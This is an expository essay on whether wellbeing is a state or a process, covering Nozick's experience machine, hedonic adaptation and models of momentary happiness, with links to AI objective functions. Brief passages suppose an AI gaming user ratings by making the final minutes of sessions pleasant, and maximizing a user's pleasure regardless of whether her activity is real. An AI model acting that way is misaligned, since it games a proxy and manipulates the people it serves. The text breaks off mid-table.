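# Whether Value Is a State or a Process, and What Follows for AI Objectives

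## The question and the terms it needs

Wellbeing is how well a life, or a part of it, goes for the person living it. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well when it contains good conditions, such as pleasure or fulfilled desires, regardless of how the person came to have them. Others hold that wellbeing depends at least partly on what the person does, or on how the events of the life connect. This disagreement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train AI systems to maximize some measured quantity. A system trained to maximize a measure of good conditions may help people in very different ways from one trained to maximize a measure of their own activity.

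Take a woman who wants to write a novel and has the use of a very capable AI. The AI could do any of these things:

- (a) give her the feeling of having written a novel, so vivid that she never doubts it;
- (b) write the novel for her;
- (c) coach her while she writes it herself;
- (d) secretly arrange setbacks and strokes of help, so that she struggles and finally triumphs.

Which option is best for her depends on what her wellbeing consists of. If it is a feeling, it is hard to do better than (a), which also spares her several years of work. If it is having what she wanted, (b) might do just as well, depending on what she wanted. If it lies in the writing, (a) and (b) both leave it out, and coaching looks better. Option (d) is harder to judge because it gives her real work and a life story that takes a good turn, but the AI has staged part of that story.

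Options (a) and (b) have well-known precedents. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Nozick (1974) imagined a tank in which electrodes stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel. He expected people to refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. The same text describes a less famous device, the result machine, which produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced. Applied to the novelist, it makes (b) harder to reject. If the AI's book were word for word the one she would have written, with the same readers and reviews, the only thing missing would be that she wrote it. Nozick suggested that perhaps what people want is to live their lives themselves, and asked why anyone wants to do an activity rather than merely experience it. He left that question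 open, and much of the later argument is about how to answer it.

### Good for whom, and when

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines wellbeing as what is ultimately good *for* a person, and distinguishes it from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Similarly, a novel may be good and benefit its readers without benefiting its author.

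The word "ultimately" sets aside whatever is good only as a means. The standard example, which Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) also uses, is wealth, which is valuable only for what it leads to. The novelist's royalties clearly belong with wealth, but her years of drafting are harder to place. An AI that makes drafting unnecessary relieves her of a burden and takes nothing from her if drafting is only a means to the book, but it removes some of the benefit if drafting is good in itself. Drafting could also be both, in which case someone has to weigh the one against the other.

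Momentary wellbeing is how well someone fares at one time, and lifetime wellbeing is how good their life is as a whole. On the additive view, lifetime wellbeing is the sum of momentary wellbeing. Velleman (1991) argues in *Well-Being and Time* that a good life is not just a string of good years. For example, a novelist who is stuck on a chapter may have a wretched month. The additive view implies that finishing the book cannot make that month less of a loss to her life, because the month adds the same amount to the total whatever follows.

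### State views and process views

On a state view, wellbeing consists in the conditions a person is in or obtains, however they came about. On a process view, it consists at least partly in what the person does, or in how the events in her life connect. The views disagree about two possible lives in which a person passes through all the same conditions (what she feels, has and believes) and which differ only in how those conditions arose. Her wellbeing can differ between the two lives on a process view, but not on a state view.

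Process views come in three main forms. The activity view, which goes back to Aristotle's idea of *eudaimonia* (living well), holds that the good consists in exercising human capacities well. On the effort view, striving against difficulty is part of what is valuable, not just a means to success. On the shape view, the value of a life depends on how its parts fit together, for instance on whether early struggles lead to later success. Someone can hold more than one of these views, but they are distinct. For example, a gifted writer who writes easily has plenty of activity but little striving.

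Philosophers often count achievement and knowledge as good in themselves. The recent paper *Autonomous Progressive Activity* argues that at least some of their value belongs instead to a type of activity closely connected with them. If that is right, some of the value attributed to a finished novel belongs to the activity of writing it.

Textbooks usually divide the field differently, into hedonism, desire-satisfaction views, and objective list views. Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad. Objective list views hold that things such as friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, treats perfectionism, which values the excellent exercise of human capacities, as a separate family. These categories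 don't determine whether a view concerns states or processes. For example, "accomplishment" on an objective list might mean having accomplished something or the process of accomplishing it, and an AI that supplies finished results can give someone at most the first.

The ambiguity also appears in AI testing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", but describes one of those aspects, character, as acting to promote good in all circumstances, which is something a person does.

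Whether value is a state or a process is a question about what kind of thing is good. It is easy to confuse with the dispute between atomists and holists, which is mostly about how the goods of different times combine. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, describes atomists as holding that how someone fares at a moment depends only on that moment, and that the order of the moments makes no difference to the total. Holists deny some important part of this. The shape view is holist by its nature. An activity view need not be, since a good hour of writing might be good in that hour whatever comes before or after it.

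### Getting what one wants

On the desire-satisfaction view, a person is better off when what she wants comes about, however it comes about. Standard versions don't require her to know about it or feel anything. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that only the occurrence of the desired state of affairs matters. The view owes much of its standing to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed, so economists came to treat satisfied preferences as wellbeing itself.

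This usually amounts to a state view, because satisfaction is a match between a want and the world, whatever produced the match. Suppose the woman wants there to be a novel about the village where her grandmother grew up. Her desire is satisfied to the same degree whether she writes it, an AI writes it or a stranger in another country happens to publish one. Against this, Velleman suggests that fulfilling a desire one has struggled for may matter more than fulfilling one in which one has invested nothing. If so, the value cannot lie in the fulfilment alone.

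But people also want to *do* things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting to write a novel, which is different from wanting the experience of writing one. If the woman wants to write the book *herself*, neither (a) nor (b) satisfies her desire, and the desire theorist can agree with the process theorist that she ought to be at her desk.

The agreement is fragile. Most desire theorists count only what a person wants for its own sake, so if she wants to write the book herself merely because she expects a machine's version to be worse, she loses nothing when a machine writes a better one. Her doing the work also counts only as long as she wants to do it, so an AI could talk her into wanting just the finished book, then hand it over and leave none of her desires unmet. Heathwood lists manipulated desires among the standing objections to the theory, with the example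 of subliminal advertising that makes people want a silly gadget.

Derek Parfit's addiction case raises the same worry. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and promises you an ample supply. If a life is better the more satisfied desires it contains, you should accept. Parfit thought few people would, and preferred a version of the theory that counts only a person's desires about her life as a whole, or large parts of it. That version handles the drug case better, but as Heathwood points out, some people have no such desires.

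Desire theorists disagree about option (d). Suppose the novelist wants her success to be her own doing and never learns that the AI arranged it. On the standard version of the theory, her desire is unfulfilled, so she is worse off in this respect. Some theorists, though, count only fulfilments that the person is aware of, because without some such limit, your life goes better when a stranger you once felt sorry for recovers from an illness, even if you never hear of it. But this limit also implies that a partner's affair does you no harm if you never discover it, and presumably that the AI's secret help does the novelist no harm either.

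A dispute about the order of explanation underlies these cases. Nozick later argued, in 1989, that a connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that this is why they desire it. A desire theorist reverses the order and says that the connection benefits a person because she wants it. The best support for the desire theory is the thought that nobody benefits from being given something she doesn't care about and never will. This is a strong objection to the idea that writing a novel would be good for a woman with no interest in writing one. It is a weaker objection to a hybrid view, on which some activities are good for people in themselves, but only for people who also want or enjoy them.

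### Pleasure as a feeling and pleasure as an activity

State views can be about goods other than pleasure. The desire-satisfaction view, for example, is usually a state view, and it gives pleasure no special place. Kraut (2024), writing on Aristotle and the value of virtue, names intellectual exploration and a sense of accomplishment as experiences that make a life go well. Both are goods of conscious life that are not simply pleasure, but they fall on different sides of the line between state and process. Exploring is something one does, whereas a sense of accomplishment is something that (a) could presumably supply.

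Pleasure itself is not clearly a state either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modern tendency to treat it as only a simple feeling in momentary consciousness. In 1949, Gilbert Ryle denied that pleasure is ever an episode of conscious experience. *Two Lectures on Varieties of Pleasure in Plato and Aristotle* (Price, 2017) translates a passage in which Aristotle calls pleasure an unimpeded "activity of the natural state". In the same sentence, Aristotle denies that pleasure is a "process", but the Greek word there is *genesis*, a coming-to-be. His unimpeded activity is still a process in the wider sense that "process view" has here, because it is something a person does.

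On the simple picture, the pleasure of writing well is a feeling that writing causes and that an electrode might cause more easily. For Aristotle, the pleasure is the unimpeded writing itself. A hedonist who accepted his account would have to care whether the woman was really writing. How the machine in (a) worked might also matter. If it merely gave her the sensation, she would miss the pleasure as well as the book. If it let her choose every sentence, she would be exercising much of the same skill, and (a) would start to resemble (c). So whether value is hedonic is a separate question from whether it is a state or a process, and a hedonist has to say what pleasure is before anyone can answer the second.

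### Objectives, rewards and proxies

The remaining terms come from computing. An objective function is the quantity that developers build or train a system to maximize. An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on its objective function. For example, a route planner compares possible routes and picks the fastest. If scenery isn't part of the score, the planner will pick a route that is one minute faster, however much less scenic it is.

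Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial, error and feedback. As OpenAI's introductory guide *Key Concepts in RL* describes it, the system, or "agent", observes something of the world at each step and chooses an action. The world changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. The agent's goal is to maximise its total reward, called the return. In the simplest case, with rewards r₁ to rₙ over n steps, the return is r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. This sum has the same form as the additive view of a life, with steps in place of moments.

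In a university lecture, Xiang (2025) defines a trajectory as a sequence of states and actions in the world. Suppose two trajectories end with the same manuscript, but in one a woman wrote it over three years and in the other an AI wrote it in an afternoon. An objective function that depends only on the final state gives them equal scores. A process theorist will object, but so may a hedonist, who holds a state view and wants to count the good and bad days along the way. Some state views therefore consider more than the final state. They all hold that, once every state is counted, it makes no further difference who or what brought those states about.

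In practice, developers can't measure wellbeing directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the thing that matters. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives the everyday examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing a set of tests as a proxy for working code. For the novelist, a developer might count finished chapters or ask her to rate the AI out of five. Option (b) would score very well on chapters, and (a) might earn the highest rating. A poor proxy is a different problem from a mistaken theory of wellbeing, though both can produce the same bad result. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that training a system towards any single proxy, including happiness, may distort the flourishing it is supposed to serve, and add that flourishing lives may include struggle.

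One response would be to include the struggle in the objective by scoring whole trajectories instead of outcomes. *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient, argues that this still misses something. Novelists revise chapters to improve their manuscripts. If revising is treated as valuable whether or not it improves anything, it becomes a ritual, but if it is treated only as a means to a better manuscript, it becomes hard to say what is good about a writer's life. The essay concludes that eudaimonia is a way of deliberating in which means and ends are not strictly separate, rather than simply a desired state or trajectory to set as a target. That is a much stronger claim than the process view needs. Someone can think it matters that the woman writes her own book and still hope to find an objective function that takes this into account.

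## Wellbeing as a sum of good moments

Of all the theories of wellbeing, hedonism looks most like an objective function already. Combined with the additive view, it makes a life worth its pleasure minus its pain, whatever caused each pleasure and whenever it came. If a life contains n episodes, each with an intensity i (negative for pain) and a duration d, then

lifetime wellbeing = i₁d₁ + i₂d₂ + … + iₙdₙ

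Suppose the novelist writes for three hours at an intensity of +2, argues with her editor for an hour at −5, and has dinner with friends for two hours at +4. Her total for the day is 6 − 5 + 8 = 9. The total would still be 9 if the argument happened at breakfast, and four and a half hours in a hot bath at +2 would have done her as much good. Real feelings vary from minute to minute, so the sum is strictly an integral. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble describes it as the area under a curve that plots momentary wellbeing against age.

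The calculation goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 listed fourteen simple kinds of pleasure, including those of piety and malevolence, and thought they could all be weighed against one another. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the rule about timing, in a line that Bramble quotes: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." John Rawls accepted that rule without being a hedonist. The leading defenders of the sum today are Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, while Roger Crisp is a prominent defender of hedonism more generally.

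Much of the theory's appeal comes from obvious cases. A toothache is bad for the person who has it. Friendship, health and success usually improve lives, and a hedonist can explain why, since they usually make people feel better. The theory also covers infants and animals, who have no life plans. And it fits the thought that nothing can benefit you without affecting your experience. It therefore avoids a problem for desire theories, which can imply that you benefit when a stranger you hoped would recover does so, even if you never hear of it.

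Adding up the moments needs a separate defence. Feldman and Bradley start from the idea that whatever is good in itself is good because of its own nature, not its surroundings, so a pleasure has the same value wherever it occurs in a life. As Raibley explains, Feldman also has to avoid counting the same pleasure twice, such as once for a dinner and again for the evening that included it. He therefore divides time into tiny intervals and gives basic value only to facts such as Jones's being happy to degree +12 at noon on a certain day. He takes the value of a life to be the sum of these basic values.

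The argument still has a gap. G. E. Moore agreed that a thing's value depends on its own nature, but held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. So a hedonist needs the further premise that the value of a life does equal the sum of the values of its moments. Anyone who prefers an improving life to a declining one with the same total will doubt that premise.

### What pleasure is

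On the sensory account, pleasure is a feeling. Lecture notes from MIT measure it in hedons, calculated by multiplying an episode's duration in seconds by its intensity, but they don't specify a unit for intensity. It is also hard to identify a feeling that a hot bath and a well-turned sentence have in common. Crisp answers that both feel enjoyable, much as scarlet and navy are both colours even though nothing looks coloured without looking a particular colour.

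Feldman gives up the search for a feeling that all pleasures share. On his attitudinal account, pleasure is being pleased about something. The novelist can be pleased that she has finished a chapter even if her back aches and she has no pleasant sensations. The formula stays the same, except that it uses how pleased she is instead of how intense a sensation is.

Attitudinal pleasure always has an object, and the object may be an illusion. Someone can be pleased that she has written a novel when she hasn't. Plain attitudinal hedonism gives her pleasure full value. Feldman has also described a version that adjusts a pleasure's value for whether its object is true. That version would let a hedonist prefer coaching her to write a novel over merely giving her the feeling of having written one, but the hedonist would have to accept that two people with exactly the same inner lives can differ in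 wellbeing.

### Experienced and remembered pleasure

Computing the sum requires measuring the moments, which Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argue is possible in *Back to Bentham?*. They call the pleasure or distress of a moment "instant utility", and propose to measure it through immediate reports, supplemented by physiological signs such as subtle facial expressions. Their zero point is the neutral feeling, which they explain by analogy with temperature. Someone who puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a warmer pail will eventually report that neither hand feels hot or cold. The neutral feeling is the same even though different conditions can produce it. However, a sum also needs equal units, and a ten-point scale doesn't guarantee that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8.

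In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) says that the integral of instant utility, its total over time, is the right way to evaluate an episode, but he defines a person's objective happiness over a period as the average. A second year exactly as pleasant as the first doubles the total but does not change the average. A hedonist who thinks a longer happy life is better than a shorter one has to use the total.

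People rarely keep such records, and when asked how an experience was, they rely on memory. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate how memory can differ from experience with a man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between the toasters, and neither his choices nor his memory reveals that one of them hurts him.

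People with normal memories make errors too. In one experiment, participants watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips while moving a knob to show how they felt. Their later ratings of the clips closely followed the average of how they felt at the most intense moment and at the end, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. Once the researchers controlled for that average, whether a clip lasted 45 seconds or two minutes made almost no difference to its rating.

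Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in 1996 among colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital, who reported their pain every 60 seconds and later rated the total. The peak-end average correlated with that rating at 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The length of the procedure, which averaged 23 minutes and varied widely, correlated with it at only 0.03.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, reported a randomized trial that applied the effect. For about half of 682 patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Staff opened each patient's assignment envelope only in the final stage, so they could not treat the groups differently earlier. The patients never learned their group.

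Both groups reported about the same worst pain, roughly 8 out of 10. Pain in the last minutes averaged 1.7 in the extended group and 2.5 in the other. Afterwards, the extended group rated the whole procedure less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale), and fewer of them ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences (8.3% against 14.0%). Over about the next five years, 53% of the extended group returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the other group. That difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors had found.

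These effects are modest, and so was the added pain. The standard procedure totaled about 100 pain-minutes (27 minutes at an average of 3.7), and one more minute at 1.7 adds less than 2%. The patients' ratings from memory still reflected how much the procedure had hurt. They correlated better with average pain (0.56) than with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or in the last three minutes (0.33). They mostly left out duration (0.10).

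A hedonist should count pleasure and pain as people experience them, not as they remember them. The extra minute added discomfort that the patient could have avoided, so in itself it made her worse off. Memory still matters to a hedonist, because recalling something can itself be pleasant or painful and because memories guide choices. If a milder memory brings someone back for an examination that catches a cancer, the suffering this prevents could far outweigh the extra minute. A hedonist can therefore approve of the longer procedure, but only because of its effects on later moments.

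The gap also matters for any AI system trained on ratings that people give afterwards. A writing assistant could improve its ratings by making the last few minutes of each session pleasant, even if the three hours before them were miserable.

### The experience machine as an argument

Even a perfect measure of pleasure would leave open whether pleasure is all that counts. Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument that it isn't. In his 1989 version, you can enter the machine for the rest of your life, you won't remember having done so, and friendly beings from another galaxy run it for everyone, so nobody needs you outside. The argument can be set out like this:

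1. If hedonism is true, the best life for a person is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.
2. The machine would give her a better balance than reality will.
3. So if hedonism is true, it would be best for her to plug in.
4. Most people judge that plugging in would not be best for them.
5. The best explanation of this judgement is that something besides pleasure, such as contact with reality or really doing things, is good for people in itself.
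6. So hedonism is probably false.

The fact that most people value reality does not imply that reality is valuable, as Buscicchi points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the experience machine. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't is not necessarily making a mistake. The argument depends on premise 5, and another explanation of why people refuse the machine would weaken it.

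### Testing the machine

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's original case to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality to the machine. But many of them seem to have been answering a different question. By Weijers's count, about a third of those who refused did not accept some part of the scenario. Some, for instance, worried that the machine might break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people. According to another study that Buscicchi describes, philosophers were no better at answering the intended question. Weijers also treated the answer that the machine is "unnatural" as a sign of an overactive imagination. That seems unfair, since one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing was that the machine confines people to a man-made reality.

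In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and then decide whether to leave it. Groups of about 24 students were given different descriptions of the real life waiting for them, or none. With no description, 54% would leave, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. Only 13% of those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison would leave, compared with 50% of those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

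Someone can value reality and still want to avoid prison, so the prison figure reveals little, although it is often compared with the refusals of Nozick's machine. The Monaco figure is more interesting because half the students turned down a life that was real and presumably offered a good deal of pleasure. Neither hedonism nor a love of reality would predict this. De Brigard attributes it to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, which could also explain why people refuse Nozick's offer. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as an influence.

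But the preference for staying put may not be irrational. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that anyone who leaves a simulation loses particular people and places, and may reasonably want to keep them. Weijers tested the importance of relationships in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Of 140 American adults, 42% thought it would be best for them to accept a place in a machine. A second group of 101 read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% of them thought it would be best to accept.

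In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) concludes that reality matters less to people than Nozick supposed, but this finding does not clearly support hedonism. Both groups read that the machine would supply improved versions of everyone they liked, yet their answers differed depending on whether the real people were still around. That should hardly have mattered if only pleasure counted.

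Weijers's fairest test concerns Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had most of his enjoyable experiences. Asked what would be best for Boris, 54.5% of students chose the machine, compared with 16% who would plug into Nozick's machine themselves. Of this difference of about 40 percentage points, Weijers attributes 16 to removing irrelevant features of the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and another 12 to splitting the stranger's past equally between machine and reality. So status quo bias seems real, but it probably explains only part of the resistance to the machine. Weijers concluded that the fairer case gives no strong evidence for or against theories that make wellbeing depend only on mental states.

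Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris's choice is still between reality and much more pleasure. Someone who thinks both are good, but pleasure counts for more, would send Boris to the machine too. When Rowland rewrote the case so that both lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

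Buscicchi objects that participants were not able to say that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation that suggested this view, and that most explained why reality matters in itself. A second objection is harder to answer. If choosing reality means giving up nothing, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it, just in case. The result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but does not show how much.

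Few of these tests separate being in contact with reality from doing things, a distinction that matters a great deal to a process view. A comparison between two versions of Boris's case comes close, by accident. In the earlier version, people in the machine really "made autonomous decisions", and about 60% of students chose the machine for him. In the later version, people only felt as though they made such decisions, and the figure was 54.5%. Chance could easily produce this gap in groups of this size, so the comparison is not good evidence that real decision-making made much difference.

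Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive. In their study, 29% of participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. A novelist who took the pill would still write her own book and see her own friends, so the higher figure is what one would expect if people mainly mind losing their real activities and relationships. But a pill is also more familiar than a tank, which may explain some of the difference. Buscicchi regards the pill case as a different thought experiment, in which the alternative to pleasure is having feelings that suit one's situation. On that reading, the 47% who refused the pill may have cared whether their happiness was a fitting response to their lives.

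### Replies and the paradox of hedonism

The experiments weaken the argument from the machine but don't refute it, so hedonists still have to explain why so many people care about reality when the pleasure is equal. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that moral judgement influences people's answers. Only a real life can help other people, so it looks better even if it is no better for the person living it. Rowland told participants to ignore the effects on others, but people can't always put moral concerns aside when asked.

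Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. This assumes that people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure, but their refusals to plug into the experience machine look like evidence that they aren't. A weaker and more plausible version is that some people may refuse because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant now, just as some avoid the dentist.

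The more familiar reply is that activity and achievement do matter, because they give pleasure. Writing can be absorbing, finishing a book is a joy, and remembering it may be a comfort for decades. So a hedonist can often recommend that the novelist write the book herself. But a hedonist can't say that she loses anything if an illusion of writing it pleases her just as much.

Nozick answers that people take pleasure in their achievements because they think the achievements are real and value them. An artist who learned that her admirers had been pretending would not conclude that she had still been right to enjoy their praise. A hedonist can accept this as psychology. A football fan's joy depends on caring who wins, but the joy may still be the only thing that does her any good. Crisp also suggests that people's high regard for accomplishment may go back to early human groups praising their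 skilled hunters. But pleasure has an evolutionary history too. Kahneman and colleagues describe it as a "go" signal that keeps an animal doing something useful, so evolutionary explanations don't clearly favour pleasure over accomplishment.

The football fan also illustrates what Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim too directly at pleasure often fail to get it. One reason is that monitoring pleasure takes attention away from the activity, so a writer who keeps checking whether she is enjoying herself is no longer absorbed in the chapter. Another is that many pleasures depend on wanting something other than pleasure. Someone who cared only about her own enjoyment would get little from a win, or from finishing a novel, because neither would matter to her.

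Sidgwick did not think this refuted hedonism, and it doesn't. Trying hard to fall asleep is a bad way to do it, but that is no reason to doubt that sleep is good. The paradox is about how to pursue pleasure, and a sensible hedonist would tell the novelist to forget about pleasure and concentrate on her book.

But the advice is for people pursuing their own pleasure. Someone else can aim directly at those people's pleasure while they think about other things, much as the doctors in the colonoscopy trial improved patients' memories of the procedure without telling them how. An AI trained to maximize the novelist's pleasure could leave her absorbed in her plot. Whether she was really writing or only seemed to be would affect the AI's objective only if it changed how much she enjoyed herself.

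## How feelings respond to change and progress

A friend or an AI trying to make the novelist permanently happy would soon find that pleasures wear off. Her first publishing contract might delight her for a month, but three years later she would hardly think about it. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. If adaptation were always complete, no change in her circumstances could make her permanently happier, and a hedonist who wanted to increase the novelist's lifetime total of pleasure would have to rely on things that keep changing.

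### The hedonic treadmill

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared the pursuit of happiness to a treadmill, on which people keep walking but stay in the same place. Seven years later, in the study that made the idea famous, Brickman and two colleagues questioned 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 others. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the paralysed group at 2.96. According to *Predicting wellbeing over one year*, early researchers concluded that even events this large have relatively small effects. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* reports that David Lykken and Auke Tellegen went further in 1996, holding that adaptation is quick, complete and inevitable, and that genes and personality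 explain nearly all the stable differences between people.

The 1978 figures are weak support for that. The paralysed group was well below the comparison group in happiness, and the study relied on people's memories of how happy they had been beforehand. Panel studies avoid this problem by asking the same people the same question year after year. In 2007 Richard Lucas reported on 679 members of a German panel who became disabled and had answered for an average of about seven years before the disability and seven years after. In this panel and a British one, life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ) and recovered little. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes Ed Diener and colleagues, who found that people adapted completely to marriage but only partly to unemployment and severe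 disability, even after many years.

Newer studies are also mixed. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* compared people who had been through a major event with similar people who had not, in 2018 and again in 2019. Those who had lost a job or suffered a traumatic event involving other people were less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group, and neither gap changed significantly over the year. But each event accounted for only about 1% of the variation in life satisfaction, and a year is a short time to look for adaptation. Among adolescent twins, *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence* found almost no effect of negative events on later wellbeing. Yet fluctuations over time made up around 60% of the variation in the twins' wellbeing at each measurement.

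Happiness can also recover for reasons other than adaptation. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, people with the worst housing damage were more often unhappy than people with none, and *Long-Term Trend in the Association Between Disaster Damage and Happiness* found that this difference shrank over the following years. But survivors who lost their homes spent about five years in cramped temporary housing before moving to permanent homes, so part of the recovery probably came from better living conditions. The study also suggests that the disaster may have lowered the standard by which survivors judged their happiness. If so, their ratings could have recovered more than their feelings did.

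Most of this research relies on questions like the one in *Do Personality Traits Moderate the Effects of Cohabitation, Separation, and Widowhood*: "How satisfied are you with your life, all things considered?" The answer is a judgement about a life, whereas a hedonist cares only about how the life feels. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* reviews evidence that feelings recover faster than life satisfaction after the death of a spouse or child. A widow might enjoy her days about as much as she used to and still think her life has gone worse. The treadmill may therefore describe pleasure better than the panel studies suggest.

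### Feeling as a measure of progress

Carver and Scheier (2012), in *Control Processes and Affect*, begin with a remark by the psychologist Gordon Allport that striving towards a goal, and not arriving, is what "confers unity". Their own theory explains why arriving might be a disappointment. It has two feedback loops, each of which works somewhat like a thermostat. One loop compares a person's present situation with her goal and prompts actions that reduce the gap. The other loop tracks how fast the gap is closing and compares that speed with the speed she needs or expects. The result of this second comparison is what she feels:

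feeling = actual rate of progress − expected rate of progress

Suppose the novelist expects to write 1,000 words a day. With 80,000 words still to go, she writes 1,500 and feels good. Months later, with only 5,000 to go, she writes 400 and feels bad. She is much closer to finishing, but her mood is worse because her pace has dropped.

On this account, good feelings tend to lead to behaviour that ends them. When someone trying to finish a book progresses faster than expected, she can ease off or turn to something else, so her progress slows again. When progress is slower than expected, the bad feeling prompts more effort, or she may give up if she comes to doubt that she can succeed. Once she has finished the book, there is no more progress to make. *The Way is the Goal* connects the theory with evidence that the good feeling from reaching a goal is usually brief. Some goals, however, have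 no end point. For someone raising children or travelling across Europe, the goal is to follow a changing course, and doing well means keeping to it.

Testing the theory is hard because anyone who slows down also ends up further from the goal, so the effects of speed and distance must be separated. *Divergent effects of distance versus velocity disturbances on emotional experiences* (Beck, Scholer and Hughes, 2017) reports two experiments, with 62 and 134 participants, in which people did simulated work for a $5 reward. Partway through, some participants lost progress they had already made and others began to progress more slowly. The researchers matched the two setbacks so that they reduced the chance of winning the money equally. Both setbacks made people more frustrated and less enthusiastic, but the effect of the slowdown lasted longer, as the theory predicts.

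Outside the laboratory, *Velocity Explains the Links between Personality States and Affect* (2017) followed people through two-week periods of daily life and found that their mood correlated with how fast they thought they were progressing. This is weaker evidence, because a good mood may lead people to judge their progress more favorably.

In *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect*, Phan and Beck (2020) gave people two tasks in a row that they were practically certain to complete. Working quickly on the first task led people to expect more time for the second, but this expectation made them happier only if the second task promised to be enjoyable or well paid. So speed may not please people for its own sake, and at least in routine work, part of its appeal seems to be the time it leaves for other things.

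### The happiness equation

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, put the role of expectations into numbers. They scanned the brains of 26 people who chose, 150 times each, between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three choices, the participants moved a cursor to show how happy they were at that moment. The equation that best fitted their answers was

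happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

where each sum runs over all the trials j from the start up to the present trial, t. The terms are:

- CR, the certain reward, if the person took the sure option;
- EV, the expected value of the gamble, if she took that instead (£1 for an even chance of £2 or nothing);
- RPE, the reward prediction error, which is what the gamble paid minus its expected value (+£1 if she wins the £2, −£1 if she gets nothing);
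- w₀, her baseline mood, and w₁ to w₃, the weights for how strongly each kind of event affects her;
- γ, a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks the influence of older trials.

The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound won on the latest trial. All three weights were positive, and the weight on surprise was larger than the weight on expectation. The equation explained about 47% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. It has no term for total winnings, which hardly seemed to matter. Participants began with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, while their mean happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance.

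Two more laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people (many of them from the original group), gave similar results. In one, the screen showed participants their total earnings throughout. In the other, the researchers hid the outcomes of half the gambles, and people were still happier after choosing a gamble with better prospects. The same pattern appeared when the researchers then put a version of the task into a smartphone game, where 18,420 unpaid players made over 200,000 ratings. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records a preregistered repeat from 2021 that mostly confirmed the findings.

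To see what happens when a reward stays high, imagine a machine that pays £2 every round, and a player who begins by thinking it pays only half the time. Her expectation starts at £1 and moves halfway towards £2 after each win. Suppose that each pound she expects adds 4 points to her happiness and each pound of surprise adds 8. (These weights are made up, but the larger one is for surprise, as in the experiments.)

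| Round | Expected | Surprise | Points this round adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.00 | £1.00 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
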